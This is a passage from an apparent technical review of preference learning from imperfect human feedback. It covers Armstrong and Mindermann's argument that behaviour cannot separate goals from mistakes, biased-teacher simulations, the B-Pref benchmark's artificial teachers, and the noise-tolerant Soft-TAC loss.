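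### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can't work out the right model of a person, however much of the person's behaviour it sees. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour.

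Suppose a person guides a robot arm to a button but tends to overshoot it. At least four descriptions fit this perfectly.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Pressing the button is good | Tries to get reward, but overshoots |
| Everything is worth zero | Produces this same behaviour whatever the reward |
| Each action this person takes is worth 1, and any other is worth 0 | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
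| Pressing the button is bad | Does what the first planner would do if every reward had the opposite sign |

More data alone can't show which reward function a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. Even then, without further assumptions, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the regret at least half the worst possible, whatever policy the robot chooses.

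Choosing the simplest description doesn't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite. The simplest description here is the one whose reward function and planner can together be written as the shortest computer program. The second and third descriptions need little more than a record of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as any description can be. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so its length is almost the same.

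The argument that the sensible description is longer than the second and third is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that the sensible description has to specify how strong each human bias is, which takes a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour alone. They present this as a conjecture, and the formal results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

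The noisily rational model has the same problem. Its choices depend on β multiplied by the reward, so someone with β = −1 who wants to avoid the button behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 who wants to press it. Algorithms rule out the first case by assuming that β can't be negative. This assumption is very reasonable, but no amount of data on the person's behaviour could confirm it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. The researchers hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a robot to infer the rest from data.

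They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or want to flatter him by losing and expect his hand to be better. She would match the bet in either case. If the robot could observe that she worked out her odds from the cards and matched the bet because the odds were good, it could infer that she wanted the money. But it would first have to work out what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is itself a hard problem.

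Calibrating with an assigned goal, as in Ghosal and colleagues' study, is more practical, because the designer knows the goal and can infer the planner from the person's behaviour. A person who is asked to press the button and usually presses it is not trying to do the opposite. If the person's behaviour changes with the assigned goal, the designer can also rule out the planner that ignores rewards. But the designer still has to assume that the inferred planner also applies when the person pursues their own goals.

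### When mistakes carry information

A robot may learn more from a teacher who makes mistakes than from one who makes none, if it knows how the teacher goes wrong. Suppose one pair of options differs by 1 unit of reward and another by 3. An optimal teacher always picks the better option in both pairs, so the robot learns only which option is better. A noisily rational teacher with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second. After 100 answers to each, the robot can infer which difference is larger, but it has to know β to infer their sizes.

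*Human irrationality* proves a more general version of this for choices between two actions. It describes cases where an optimal person's policy gives no information about which of many reward functions is true, while a noisily rational person's policy identifies it completely.

Systematic errors can be informative too. The researchers simulated eight kinds of imperfect planning by changing one part of the calculation of action values at a time, such as the discount or the chance of each outcome. They ran 20 random problems with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the robot the correct model of the person. For seven of the eight kinds, 30 observed actions revealed more about the reward than an optimal person's actions did, at some strength of the error. The exception was a bias that makes losses count more than gains. Extreme versions of the errors often revealed less than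 optimal actions did.

A simulated driving task shows why a bias can help. A driver has to merge between two cars, and the four possible reward functions differ in the weight they give to speed. The robot has to identify the true reward function, and the table shows how much of the necessary information it obtained.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Share of the information obtained |
|---|---|
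| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 41% |
| 7 steps | 0.3% |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four reward functions. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, so a robot that correctly models this short planning horizon can learn from the manoeuvre how much the driver cares about speed.

The same behaviour can be worse than no data if the robot has the wrong model of the person. When the robot assumed that biased people were noisily rational, it sometimes gave the true reward a lower probability than it had before seeing any behaviour. But in many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. For short-sighted people, even assuming a different form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

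This result seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' optimistic one because the two studies measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure how far the best estimate is from the truth. *Human irrationality* measures the probability that the robot gives to the true reward, which can fall sharply even if the best estimate is close. In the example where the robot settled on 0.89, the error in the best estimate would barely change after a few thousand answers, while the probability of the true reward would keep falling.

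All the people in *Human irrationality* were simulated, because researchers can't assign a real person a bias or look up their true reward. The study therefore shows how much a robot could learn from a correct model of human error, but not how to find that model.

### What artificial teachers leave out

Many researchers use the artificial teachers in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) to test whether an algorithm can cope with human error. The benchmark has two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm. Its perfect teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward under a hand-written reward function. Five other teachers each differ from the perfect teacher in one way.

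| Teacher | What it does | If the robot repeats the question |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the noisily rational rule with β = 1 | Errors tend to cancel |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random | Errors tend to cancel |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | It makes the same error again |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | It still gives no answer |
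| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close | It calls them equal again |

The myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step before the end, so a moment 20 steps earlier counts 12% as much as the last one. It is the only one of the five teachers that makes a systematic error about which clip is better. The skip and equal teachers never prefer the worse clip, and on the four-legged walking robot they were more useful than the perfect teacher. The stochastic and mistake teachers, which do give wrong answers, often led to poor results.

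Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of these teachers exactly matches real people, and suggest combining them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, using good/bad ratings of simulated walking robots. They programmed 30 users, each of whom gave different weights to three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency. For every rating, a program picked one of the five types of noise at random and applied it. This altered 16% of the ratings at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher one.

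The 16% and 28% are the shares of labels that were altered, and not all of those labels were wrong. The settings imply that the stochastic and mistake rules together reversed about 10 to 12% of all labels at the lower level and 13 to 14% at the higher one. The other altered labels were missing, neutral or changed by the myopic rule. Much of the increase was therefore probably in missing and neutral labels, which do less damage than reversed ones.

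The stochastic rule is also much noisier here than one might expect at β = 1. A user's score for a clip runs from 0 to 1, and the user calls the clip good if the score is above 0.5. At β = 1, the stochastic rule labels even the best possible clip correctly only 62% of the time. At the higher noise level, β = 0.5, this falls to 56%, close to chance.

Kim and colleagues focused mainly on the third premise, that everyone has the same goal. Their method, PREC, sorts users into groups with similar preferences while learning a reward for each group. With three or five groups, its policies suited the 30 users better than a single policy trained on everyone's labels, and the advantage largely held at both noise levels. The researchers left tests with real people to future work.

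The artificial teachers omit many of the errors and mismatches that researchers have found in people. Their standards don't drift, and they don't rate a step differently because the robot used to be worse. They don't judge skill when the reward measures results, or form beliefs about what the robot will do next. They also don't intervene later when a robot often fails, or always turn the steering wheel too far. The Q-OIL study's simulated teacher is closer to people in one respect, the timing of its interventions, which the researchers fitted to human data.

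An algorithm that does well with the B-Pref teachers can therefore handle some missing answers, short-sightedness and random error in feedback about a known reward. For most of these errors, the first two premises of the averaging argument are true by design, so the tests can't show whether those premises hold for people.

### When a loss function tolerates wrong labels

A designer can also change how strongly the algorithm reacts to a label that conflicts with its predictions. Algorithms that learn from comparisons usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the noisily rational rule. This loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in an answer that the label contradicts. If the model scores one clip 10 units higher than another and the person accidentally picks the lower-scoring clip, that label alone adds about 10 to the loss.

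Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a loss called Soft-TAC that can't exceed 2:

L = 1 − y tanh(αΔ).

Δ is the difference between the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips, y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the loss changes. With a very large α, the loss is 0 if the model puts the clips in the same order as the person and 2 if it doesn't. The losses for the two possible labels always add up to 2, which makes the loss symmetric.

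Suppose the label for a pair is wrong with probability η. The expected loss is then

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L,

where L is the loss for the correct label. If η is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so getting the pair right still gives the lowest expected loss.

When noise is uniform, η is the same for every pair, so the formula shifts and shrinks the total loss without changing which reward function has the lowest one. Under non-uniform noise, η varies from pair to pair, for example because some clips are harder to tell apart. Pairs with more noise then count for less, which could change the best compromise if no reward function fits all the correct labels. Muslimani and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires that η be below 50% for every pair and that some reward function the model can represent order every pair correctly. It also assumes unlimited data and lets α go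 to infinity. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric and lacks this guarantee, although it won't necessarily give a worse result.

The condition on η must hold for each pair, so an average error rate of 14% isn't enough. If most labellers misjudge a particular pair because the camera hides depth, η is above 50% for that pair, the factor becomes negative, and the algorithm does better by learning the wrong order. The pen comparisons fail the condition if the hand-written reward is the standard, because their average error rate is above 50%, so the rate for some pairs must be too. They might meet it if the standard is whatever the labellers were judging, but then the algorithm would learn that goal instead of the hand-written reward.

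People with different goals can also satisfy the condition. If 60% of labellers prefer the fast path and 40% the smooth one, the algorithm can learn only what the majority wants.

Tests with human labels haven't shown that Soft-TAC is clearly better than cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues trained a Moon lander on 148 comparisons made by one of the researchers. It reached the landing pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). They also converted Kharyal and colleagues' ratings of the reaching arm and the hopper into comparisons. Soft-TAC did somewhat better on the arm (p = 0.055) and about equally well on the hopper (p = 0.40).

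The clearest improvement was in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where cars trained with Soft-TAC completed a lap about seven seconds faster. The labels in that test came from recorded lap times, with the faster lap always preferred, so they contained no human errors. The model could adjust only the weight on progress along the track, and some labels didn't fit any of the weights tried. With cross-entropy, those labels kept the weight down at 0.5, whereas with Soft-TAC they had little effect and the weight rose to 7.
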